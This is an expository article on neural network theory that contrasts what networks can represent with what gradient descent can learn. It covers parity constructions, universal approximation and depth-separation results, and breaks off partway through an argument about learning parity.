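# Representational capacity and learnability in neural networks: does the number of units or the way they are connected matter more?

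## What separates representing a function from learning it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple part called a unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each input by an adjustable number called the connection's weight, adds the results to a constant called the unit's bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Older work often used a threshold function, which outputs 1 (the unit "fires") if the sum passes some level and 0 if it doesn't.

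Units are usually arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers between input and output. The connection pattern determines which units feed into which others and which connections must share a weight. In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights.

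Training begins with small random weights and a set of examples labelled by the target function, which the network is meant to learn. A loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for instance by averaging the squared differences. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss most, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) showed how to calculate the direction efficiently in networks with hidden layers. A backward pass carries the error from the output back through the connections, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

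A network has the representational capacity for a function if some setting of its weights computes it, and the function is learnable if training finds such a setting with feasible data and computing time. People who ask whether the number of units matters more than the way they are connected are usually asking about both capacity and learnability, and the answers can differ.

### Three-bit parity by hand

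The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are on, and 0 otherwise. It is difficult for a network because flipping any single bit flips the answer, so the most similar inputs need opposite outputs.

A network with three hidden threshold units can compute the parity of three bits. Each hidden unit connects to all three inputs with weight 1, so its sum is the number of bits that are on. The units have thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the first fires when at least one bit is on, the second when at least two are, and the third only when all three are. The output adds the hidden units with weights +1, −1 and +1.

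| Bits on | Fires at 1 or more | Fires at 2 or more | Fires at 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |

The recipe extends to any number of bits, with one hidden unit per bit and alternating signs. For three bits, it also gives the smallest threshold network that connects only adjacent layers. Fung and Li (2001) proved in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates* that such networks need n hidden units to compute n-bit parity for every n up to 4.

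That minimum no longer applies when the connection pattern changes. If the three inputs also connect directly to the output, each with weight 1, the network needs only the hidden unit that fires when two or more bits are on, with an output weight of −2. With zero, one, two and three bits on, the output is 0, 1, 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 2 = 1, which is parity. This takes one hidden unit and seven weights, compared with three hidden units and twelve weights in the layered network. *N-bit parity neural networks*, by Liu, Hohil and Smith, generalises a directly connected three-bit solution to N bits, using about N/2 hidden units. If each hidden unit also feeds all the later ones, in a cascade, the number falls to roughly log₂(N + 1), according to *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks*, by Wilamowski, Hunter and Malinowski. For 1,023 bits, that is nine or ten hidden units.

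So far, someone who already knew the target function has written down the weights, without data or training. Gradient descent cannot train the network in the table, because the derivative of a threshold unit is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, which gives no direction in which to change the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore replaced the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function, and trained networks on parity problems of two to eight bits. With four bits and four hidden units, one run reached a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen input patterns. The solution was close to a mirror image of the hand-built design, with the number of active hidden units equal to the number of zeros in the input instead of the number of ones. A rerun of the parity experiment published online by cybertronai, with as many hidden units as bits,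 reached the textbook solution from only some of its random starting weights.

This was encouraging, but the training set contained every possible input, so the experiment could not test how the network would handle inputs not in its training data. Success on four bits also does not carry over to long inputs. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that parity is a standard example of a function that networks can express perfectly but gradient descent cannot learn efficiently.

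### From existence to gradient descent

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) says that a class of functions can represent a target if some function f in the class equals the target on every input. This definition doesn't require that anyone could compute f or find it from data. It also means little until one specifies the class, because the class of all functions can represent every target, including undecidable problems.

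Researchers who prove that networks can represent a function tend to acknowledge that this does not show the function can be learned. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), which constructs differentiable systems that carry out logical rules, treats expressivity as necessary but not sufficient for learnability. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that there are networks whose outputs have prescribed topological features, such as a given number of holes, but notes that the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent consistently reaches them.

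There is a lot of room between "it exists" and "gradient descent finds it". The statistician Cosma Shalizi marked out the steps in an entry of his online notebooks, *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024). Slightly condensed, and with three-bit parity as the running case, they are:

1. The class contains the function exactly. The threshold network above shows this for parity.
2. The class contains functions as close to the target as anyone likes. Universal approximation theorems, which promise this for any reasonable function given a wide enough hidden layer, belong here. So does parity with logistic output units, which reach 0 or 1 exactly only with infinitely large weights.
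3. The target is the one function that minimises the expected loss, meaning the loss averaged over everything that could turn up. (If the class can only approach the target, then pushing the expected loss towards its lower limit must push the function towards the target.) For parity this needs all eight inputs to have some chance of occurring.
4. Minimising the average loss on a finite sample gives a function that converges on the target as the sample grows.
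5. Some algorithm, given finite data, produces estimates that converge on the target.
6. A tractable algorithm does so.
7. Gradient descent, or whichever close relative of it everybody happens to use, does so.

Statements 1 and 2 are pure mathematics about sets of functions. Probability enters with the expected loss, and the amount of computation is considered only near the end. The entry is a working note without proofs, but it is easy to check that the steps are distinct. Trying every combination of weights on a fine enough grid is an algorithm, and it is feasible for three bits, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights. Parity on an unknown subset of many bits can be learned tractably by treating each noiseless example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solving the system by Gaussian elimination, but this doesn't help someone training a network by gradient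 descent.

A general theorem establishes one of these gaps. Approximation theory often gives a rate at which the error can shrink as the network grows. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that, for the classes of functions they studied, no algorithm that works from point samples of the target, including SGD, can achieve these rates. A better optimiser would therefore not close the gap.

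Even the last statement on the list is weaker than what a practitioner wants, because a method can converge as the data grow without limit and still need more examples than anyone will ever collect. A useful definition of learnability requires the method to succeed with limited data and computing time.

### Three kinds of error

Statisticians have a bookkeeping device that lines up with these steps. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four functions. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor there could be, $f^*_F$ the best one in the chosen family $F$, $f_n$ the member of $F$ with the lowest average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the function that the optimiser returns when it stops. With $E(f)$ for expected loss, and averaging over random draws of the training set, the excess error splits into

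$$\underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error arises when the network cannot exactly represent the target function. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and optimisation error comes from an algorithm that fails to find the best fit to that sample.

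Three-bit parity illustrates all of them. Suppose the eight inputs are equally likely and the loss is the share of inputs the network gets wrong. A network with two hidden threshold units can get every input right except 111. One unit fires when at least one bit is 1, the other fires when at least two are, and their output weights are +1 and −1. By Fung and Li's theorem, no layered network with two hidden threshold units gets all eight inputs right, so the approximation error is exactly 1/8, and more data cannot reduce it.

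The third unit reduces the approximation error to zero. But if the training set lacks 111, an output weight of 0 on that unit fits the examples as well as +1 does, and a learner that settles on 0 again gets one input in eight wrong, which is estimation error. If the training set contains all eight patterns, any remaining error comes from optimisation. Rumelhart and colleagues found this kind of error on two-bit parity, the exclusive-or problem. In hundreds of runs, two got stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, and the output was 0.5 for two of the four patterns.

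Bottou and Bousquet also tabulate how the terms typically move:

| | Larger family of functions | More examples | Less exact optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | | |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | |
| Optimisation error | no direction given | no direction given | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

Adding units enlarges the family of functions a network can represent. The classical account therefore explains how adding units affects approximation and estimation, but not whether it makes the network easier or harder to optimise. The rest of the analysis doesn't answer this question either, because it holds the family fixed and assumes a loss with a single minimum, an assumption that doesn't hold in general for networks with hidden units.

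Another weakness of the split for neural networks is that it treats $f_n$ as unique, whereas the missing-111 example shows two settings of the weights that fit the sample perfectly and disagree elsewhere. Which one is found depends on the training method, so estimation and optimisation are no longer separate. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, uses a close variant of the split, mainly to organise the field. Telgarsky also notes that the usual family, every weight setting of a fixed architecture, can seem too broad. The networks that gradient descent reaches would be a more realistic family, but existing theory covers these only very near the start of training and very late in it.

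### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Whether units or connections matter more is a separate question for each kind of error, and the answers can differ even on a toy problem. Two hidden units are enough to represent exclusive-or without direct connections from input to output, but adding more made training much faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with thirty-two. The connections may also have affected training, since both runs that got stuck had two hidden units and no direct connections. Two failures are too few to establish that, and Rumelhart and colleagues did not know how often such local minima occur.

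The effects of the number of units and the number of weights are also hard to separate, because widening a network usually increases both. Two adjacent fully connected layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them, and doubling both widths raises that to 40,000. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) widened a network but kept the number of weights constant by deleting connections at random before training. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At its standard width of 64 channels and 11.7 million weights, the network classified 68.03% of test images correctly. At width 181 with the same number of weights it reached 70.66%, against 70.91% for the full version of that width, which has 90.7 million. Widening the network without adding weights therefore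 produced nearly all of the gain. At width 256, however, accuracy with 11.7 million weights fell to 70.53%, while the full version's rose to 71.89%.

A fully connected network can't gain units while keeping the same number of weights unless it loses connections or some other layer shrinks. Golubeva and colleagues tried both. Widening the network while removing connections improved performance, but narrowing alternate layers and widening the rest gave almost no benefit.

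Networks with similar numbers of parameters can also require very different amounts of computation. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. With patches 8 pixels across, the model has 86.5 million parameters and requires 78.5 billion arithmetic operations per image. With patches 64 pixels across, it has slightly more parameters, 95.3 million, but requires only 0.93 billion operations. Matching models by parameter count can therefore leave a more than eightyfold difference in computation. Sharing weights between layers also changes the relationship between the two, because it reduces the number of parameters without reducing the arithmetic.

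Matching models by computation can also make a comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers shrank the baseline, the language model BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers so that it would use as much computation as a new model with 425 million parameters and 40 layers. A baseline that small may perform worse simply because it lacks capacity.

The choice of measure can even change whether width or depth looks better. When Dehghani and colleagues scaled a small vision transformer, extra width helped more at low parameter or operation counts, and extra depth helped more at high ones. When they compared running time instead, a 48-layer model lost its clear advantage over a wide model of similar size, because layers have to run one after another while the units within a layer can run in parallel. They recommend reporting all the measures and consider the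 parameter count the most misleading when reported alone. People often treat it as a measure of a model's capacity, which is wrong when architectures differ in any nontrivial way. They consider how to compare capacity across architectures an open research problem.

Claims about learnability must also specify the training, including the data, the number of steps and how well the experimenter tuned the settings for each network. One example is a large image network trained on a short and a long schedule. The short schedule was well ahead early on but finished clearly worse, so an experimenter who stopped both runs early would have picked the wrong one, even though both runs had the same number of units and weights and the same connection pattern.

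## What can a network represent, given its width and depth?

If the weights can take any values at all, one hidden layer suffices for almost everything, so long as nobody limits its width. Cybenko proved this in 1989 for S-shaped units. Let $\sigma$ be a continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right, and let $f$ be any continuous function on the cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Then for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there are a number of units $m$ and a setting of the weights for which

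$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

differs from $f(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every point of the cube.

Mathematicians call results like this universal approximation theorems, and Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) survey them in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*. In 1991, Hornik extended Cybenko's theorem to every continuous $\sigma$ that is bounded and not constant. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous $\sigma$ works exactly when it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree, so a sum of cubics, for example, is still at most a cubic.

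With a single input and threshold units, the proof is simple. If $f$ never changes faster than $C$ per unit of input, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal steps and assign a unit to each. Each unit fires from the start of its step onwards, and its output weight is the change in $f$ since the start of the previous step. The weighted sum is a staircase that equals $f$ at the start of every step and differs from it by at most $C/m$ elsewhere. With $C=1$, a hundred units keep the error within 0.01.

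For networks with several inputs, Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well, a standard theorem of functional analysis would give a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube, not zero everywhere, such that every possible unit averages to zero when weighted by it. As a unit's S-curve gets steeper, it approaches a step that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so the mass on every such side must total zero. Only a distribution that is zero everywhere has that property, which is a contradiction. The argument is short and general, but it does not show how large $m$ has to be.

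### The price of accuracy

Suppose the target has $r$ bounded derivatives. One natural scheme cuts the cube into cells of side $h$ and uses a Taylor polynomial in each. The error is about $h^r$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $h\approx\varepsilon^{1/r}$, and the number of cells is $h^{-d}=\varepsilon^{-d/r}$. If $r=2$ and the error is 0.01, then, ignoring constant factors, two inputs require 100 cells, ten inputs require $10^{10}$, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, requires $10^{784}$. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality.

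DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating functions of $d$ variables with $r$ bounded derivatives to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters. The theorem covers any method, neural or otherwise, whose parameters vary continuously with the target function. Yarotsky applied it to ReLU networks in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) and gave a construction whose number of weights is within a factor of about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ of this bound.

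Without the condition, networks can do better, though not by enough. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, found the exact rate. With $N$ units in each of $L$ layers and weights of bounded size, the worst error over all targets of smoothness $r$ is, up to constant factors,

$$(N^2L^2\log N)^{-r/d}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, $N$ and $L$ enter only through their product, which is the total number of units. So for the hardest smooth targets, arranging a given number of units into layers differently has almost no effect on the achievable error, but it does change the number of weights, which is about $N^2L$. In the ten-input example, an error of 0.01 takes about 100,000 units. A network with those units in a few wide layers has about $10^{10}$ weights, while a deep, narrow one has only about 100,000. With twenty inputs, the number of units needed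 rises to $10^{10}$, so the curse of dimensionality remains.

Nagler's networks pack the Taylor coefficients of the cells into the digits of the weights and read them back out. A small change in the target can alter a stored digit and make a weight jump, which is how the construction gets around the 1989 bound. But once the digits of a weight carry information, counting weights loses some of its meaning. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example, the family

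$$\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)),$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number. It has three parameters, and it can come as close as anyone likes to every continuous function on $[0,1]$. The rounding cuts the interval into steps, and some value of $\theta_2$, usually an enormous one, brings all the steps to roughly the right heights at once. Mao and Xu therefore count bits instead of parameters. By that count, neither neural networks nor any other method fundamentally improves on the rates that classical approximation achieves.

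### Targets that escape the curse

All of this concerns the worst function in a very large class. In 1993 Barron identified a smaller class that one hidden layer can approximate well in any dimension. Write the target as a mixture of waves, where the wave with frequency vector $w$ has amplitude $\tilde f(w)$, and define

$$\|f\|_B=\int\|w\|\,|\tilde f(w)|\,dw.$$

The quantity $\|f\|_B$ is small when the target $f$ consists mostly of slow waves. If it is finite, then for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius $\rho$, there is a network with $m+1$ S-shaped units whose mean squared error is at most $4\rho^2\|f\|_B^2/m$. For example, if $\rho\|f\|_B$ is 5, about 10,000 units are enough to bring the error down to 0.01, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand.

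The rate arises because a target with a finite norm can be written as an average of single units, and the average of $m$ of those units, drawn at random, approximates the target with a mean squared error proportional to $1/m$, whatever the dimension.

The bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. For the bell-shaped function $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, the amplitudes $\tilde f$ also form a bell curve and the norm is at most $\sqrt d$, so the bound becomes $4\rho^2d/m$. The number of units needed for a given error then grows only in proportion to $d$. But a target that varies rapidly in many directions can have a norm so large that the theorem is useless. Mao and Xu attribute many of the results that avoid the curse of dimensionality to the class of functions, which contains much less variety, rather than to any superiority of the network.

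Depth can also substitute for width. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar's survey, Hanin and Sellke showed in 2017 that ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, one output and unlimited depth can approximate every continuous function on the cube if each layer has $d+1$ units, and that no smaller width is enough. For example, a network with one input and a single unit per layer cannot produce an output that rises and then falls, because each layer either preserves the order of its inputs, reverses it or flattens part of it. Two units per layer are enough to produce such an output.

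### Labels, programs and shapes

Another measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a network can label with every possible pattern of 0s and 1s by changing its weights. Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the largest VC dimension a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers can have lies between $c\,WL\log(W/L)$ and $C\,WL\log W$, where $c$ and $C$ are constants. A network with a million weights in twenty layers can therefore reach roughly ten times the VC dimension of one with a million weights in two layers.

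These bounds do not depend on the number of units. Golubeva and colleagues widened an image classifier without adding weights or layers, and its accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. A bound of this kind would have stayed the same, so the extra units probably did not help by letting the network fit more labellings.

Networks with enough layers can also carry out programs. A threshold unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 1.5 and OR if its threshold is 0.5, and a unit with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes NOT. For inputs of a given length, any program that runs for a polynomial number of steps unrolls into a circuit with polynomially many of these gates. Vardi and Shamir (2020) note in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that threshold networks of polynomial size and depth compute exactly the functions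 in the complexity class P/poly, which includes every function an efficient algorithm can compute. ReLU networks can do the same at about twice the size, because for whole numbers $s$ and $t$ the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$ is 1 if $s$ is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. So if a task has an efficient algorithm and a reasonably large, deep network still fails to learn the task, a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation.

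A third measure is the shape of the set of outputs. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* proves that a network with $d$ inputs, $3d+2$ hidden units and $d+1$ ReLU outputs can give its set of outputs the topology of a sphere. With two inputs, for example, eight hidden units can close a flat sheet into something like a hollow ball. Each output is a pyramid-shaped bump, and the bumps overlap around the origin. Every point outside them goes to zero, which joins the whole edge of the sheet at one point.

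The arrangement matters here too. The general construction, which glues separate spheres together, uses 18 hidden units to produce the same number of holes of each kind as the surface of a doughnut. A construction that combines two circles uses 10. These sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The paper conjectures that $d+1$ hidden units are enough for a sphere, which would reduce the number from eight to three.

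### The sawtooth

Nagler's rate makes the arrangement of units look almost irrelevant, but it describes the worst case over all smooth functions. For some particular functions the arrangement matters enormously. The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. Its building block is the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

$$\tau(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12).$$

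As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $\tau(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and falls back to 0. Suppose a second copy takes this output as its input. While $x$ covers the first half of the interval, $\tau(x)$ covers all of $[0,1]$, so the second copy traces a complete tent. It traces another while $x$ covers the second half and $\tau(x)$ returns from 1 to 0. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so $k$ copies produce $2^{k-1}$ peaks and $2^k$ straight pieces. The network has $k$ hidden layers of two units each, because the weighted sum at the end of one copy merges into the sums at the start of the next.

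Along a line, each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer bends the function at one point at most. The sawtooth has $2^k-1$ bends between 0 and 1, according to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), so a network with one hidden layer needs at least $2^k-1$ units to represent it exactly.

| Copies of the tent map | Units in the deep network | Straight pieces | Units in one hidden layer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
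| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

Telgarsky gave the general reason in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). Adding two piecewise linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, while composing them can give the product. A ReLU network with $m$ units in each of $l$ hidden layers therefore has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces along a line, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

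Much of the reduction in the number of units comes from adding a second hidden layer. One layer of 1,024 units can produce the sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, and a second such layer, applied to the output of the first, produces all 1,048,576. Together they use 2,048 units instead of about a million. If the two layers are fully connected, though, there are still about a million weights between them, whereas the network of 40 units has 80 weights in total.

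Telgarsky showed that letting a shallow network approximate the sawtooth, rather than represent it exactly, does not greatly reduce the number of units it needs. The proof relies on counting how often each function crosses the level ½. If the shallow network's output crosses it much less often than the sawtooth does, there are long stretches where the output stays on one side while the sawtooth swings back and forth, so the output is on the wrong side for about half the swings. The resulting theorem gives, for every $k$, a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate to within an average distance of 1/64. For $k=20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, while the shallow one would need more than a million. The comparison is less impressive for small $k$, since the deep network is allowed more units than the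 shallow one until $k$ reaches 13. A later version of the theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the deep network's depth and number of units from order $k^3$ to order $k^2$.

The sawtooth is only limited evidence for the value of depth. Gradient descent fails to learn it even when the network is deep enough. The deep network needs few units, but its slope doubles with each copy of the tent map and passes a million at $k=20$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that the advantage of depth disappears when network size is measured by a norm of the weights instead of the number of units, because the norm must grow exponentially with $k$ at every depth. If the tent is less than half its original height, composing it with itself produces no new oscillations, only a smaller and smaller tent.

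Telgarsky also proved that depth has limits. If somewhat more than $p\,l^2$ points are labelled at random (the exact number includes a logarithmic factor), then with high probability no setting of the weights in a network with $p$ parameters and $l$ layers gets more than three quarters of the labels right. So although a deep narrow network can produce one very regular labelling of $2^k$ points, it can produce almost none of the others when $k$ is large.

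### What one more layer can save

The sawtooth separates very deep networks from much shallower ones. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can also make an exponential difference. Their "2-layer" and "3-layer" networks have one and two hidden layers, because they count the output layer.

The target function depends almost only on the distance of the input from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate such a function. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the sums going into the second layer add these up to give the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of one variable to the result. This takes a width of at most a constant times $d^{19/4}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. With one hidden layer, every network narrower than $ce^{cd}$ has a mean squared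 error of at least $c$, for some constant $c>0$ that does not depend on $d$.

The proof that one layer fails uses the fact that each unit varies in only one direction, so its frequencies all lie on a single line through the origin. The input distribution in the theorem thickens each line into a tube. Far from the origin, a tube covers an exponentially small share of all directions. The target's frequencies are spread equally over every direction, so covering them takes exponentially many tubes. The result describes growth and is of little use for judging practical sizes, because the polynomial $d^{19/4}$ is already about three billion at $d=100$.

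*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gave a simpler proof for functions of the inner product of two unit vectors, assuming the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large. Under a similar assumption, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) proved an exponential gap at a fixed accuracy for a target that changes at a bounded rate on a ball of radius 1, so the gap does not require a wildly oscillating target.

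Whether a second hidden layer saves exponentially many units depends on the input distribution as well as the target function. Hsu and colleagues proved that if the inputs are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function with a bounded rate of change to any fixed accuracy.

For years nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths beyond this first step. Vardi and Shamir explained why by showing that any network of fixed depth and polynomial width, however large its weights, can be approximated by a deeper network with moderate weights, most of whose layers form a threshold circuit. A proof that some function needs more than a given number of ReLU layers would therefore also yield a threshold circuit that provably needs many layers. If the shallower ReLU network has three or more hidden layers, such a proof would settle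 questions about circuits that have been open for decades. With five or more, the natural-proofs barrier would also apply. This theorem of Razborov and Rudich rules out most known methods of proving such lower bounds if certain pseudorandom functions exist, as is widely believed.

The argument assumes that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) dropped that assumption and proved an exponential gap in width at every fixed depth. For each $h\ge1$, there is a function of $d$ inputs that a network with $h+1$ hidden layers can compute with width of order $d^4$. Every network with $h$ hidden layers and width up to $2^d/(2dh)$ has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on that function. For $d=50$ and $h=2$, that width is more than five trillion.

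The construction starts with a function that is hard for networks of some depth and places $2^d$ small copies of it near the corners of a cube. It shifts the corners slightly so that no flat boundary touches more than $d$ copies. Each ReLU unit in the first layer switches on or off along one flat boundary, so $w$ units affect at most $wd$ copies. On all the others, the first layer is linear and merges into the second. This leaves a network with one layer fewer, and the function is already too hard for a network of that depth. The shifts are so delicate that the copies must be exponentially small. Enlarging them again puts all the inputs exponentially far from the origin, unlike in any ordinary dataset. Whether a comparable gap exists at ordinary scales is still open.

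Some results concern exact computation instead. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, describe functions of $n$ bits that a network of constant width computes with depth $n+1$. Any network that computes them exactly must satisfy (width)$^{\text{depth}}\ge c\,2^n$ for some constant $c$. For 100 bits, depth 10 requires a width of about a thousand and depth 5 a width of about a million. The bound relies on infinite precision, because a threshold circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute the output truncated to exponentially fine precision.

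Nobody knows whether exact computation ever requires more than two hidden layers when width is unlimited. Safran reports that Rueß and colleagues proved that two are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of up to nine inputs. Even if two are always enough, the layers may have to be very wide. Safran constructed a moderately varying function on the ordinary cube that a network with three hidden layers can compute with polynomial width, while a network with two needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ units in its first layer.

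### How many pieces ordinary networks have

These theorems concern the best possible weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) asked how many linear pieces a ReLU network has with ordinary weights. Along a line through the input space, a network with $U$ units has at least 1 piece, as when all weights are zero, and at most $2^U$. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number is proportional to $U$, regardless of depth. A deep network with 40 units therefore typically has a few dozen pieces along the line, rather than a million.

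Each unit adds a bend wherever the sum of its inputs crosses a particular level. With ordinary random weights, this sum changes at a moderate rate, so it crosses the level only a few times over a given stretch of input, whether the unit is in an early or a late layer. The sawtooth is fragile for the same reason. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

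They also tracked fully connected networks during training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. At the start, the networks had almost exactly one piece per unit along lines through the data. The number fell slightly early on, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data, while the networks reached 95 to 98% accuracy. On a flat two-dimensional slice, a network with three layers of 64 units had about 40,000 pieces, roughly the square of its number of units (192). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, reports that the number of regions in higher dimensions also grows similarly on average in deep and shallow networks, and that the shallow ones had slightly more in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments.

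The theorem does not guarantee that the average number of pieces stays low throughout training. It stays low only if the slopes inside the network stay moderate and the biases do not bunch together, and training could in principle break either condition. The slopes in the sawtooth double with every layer. Reading handwritten digits hardly requires such steep slopes, so the experiments leave open whether training on a task that rewards rapid oscillation would increase the number of pieces.

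## Why does gradient descent fail on functions a network can represent?

Finding good weights can be hard for any algorithm, not only for gradient descent. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that fitting a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast way of finding one would also quickly solve many other problems, such as scheduling, for which nobody has a fast algorithm. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that fitting remains hard even if a network of the same kind labelled the data, which guarantees that a perfect fit exists.

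Cryptography gives a more general reason to expect failures. Networks of polynomial size can represent whatever an efficient algorithm can compute, so training that always found the best fit would learn all such functions, including those that cryptographers design to be unpredictable from examples. If secure cryptography is possible, training must therefore fail on some functions that networks can represent.

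How hard it is to fit a network depends on how precisely the computer stores the weights and on the nonlinear function in the units. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study how hard it is to decide whether a given network has weights that bring the loss below a given level. If the weights can be any real numbers, then even with one hidden layer this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers think that is harder than an NP-complete problem, because a solution may have no short description to check. If the weights have a limited number of digits, as they do on real computers, the problem is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks but #P-hard for deep networks whose units apply a polynomial such as squaring. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

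The difference comes from the size of the numbers inside the network. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so squaring 3 twenty times gives a number with about 500,000 digits. Multiplying by an ordinary weight adds only a few digits per layer. In a deep squaring network, computing even one chosen binary digit of the gradient is #P-hard, whereas a backward pass through a ReLU network takes polynomial time. The hardness proof for fitting uses an unusual loss function that extracts a single digit from an enormous number. For a standard loss, Doron-Arad and Mossel have only a somewhat weaker result.

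All these results concern the worst possible dataset for a given network. They don't identify a natural function on which training fails, or show that a larger network would fail too. Parity allows a more specific argument.

### The parity argument

Suppose the label is the parity of some of the $n$ input bits, and the learner does not know which. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set $S$ of bits is the product

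$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

There are $2^n$ possible sets. For two different sets $S$ and $S'$, the product $\chi_S\chi_{S'}$ is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them, because each shared bit appears squared, which equals 1. This parity is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. Two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, even if their sets differ by a single bit.

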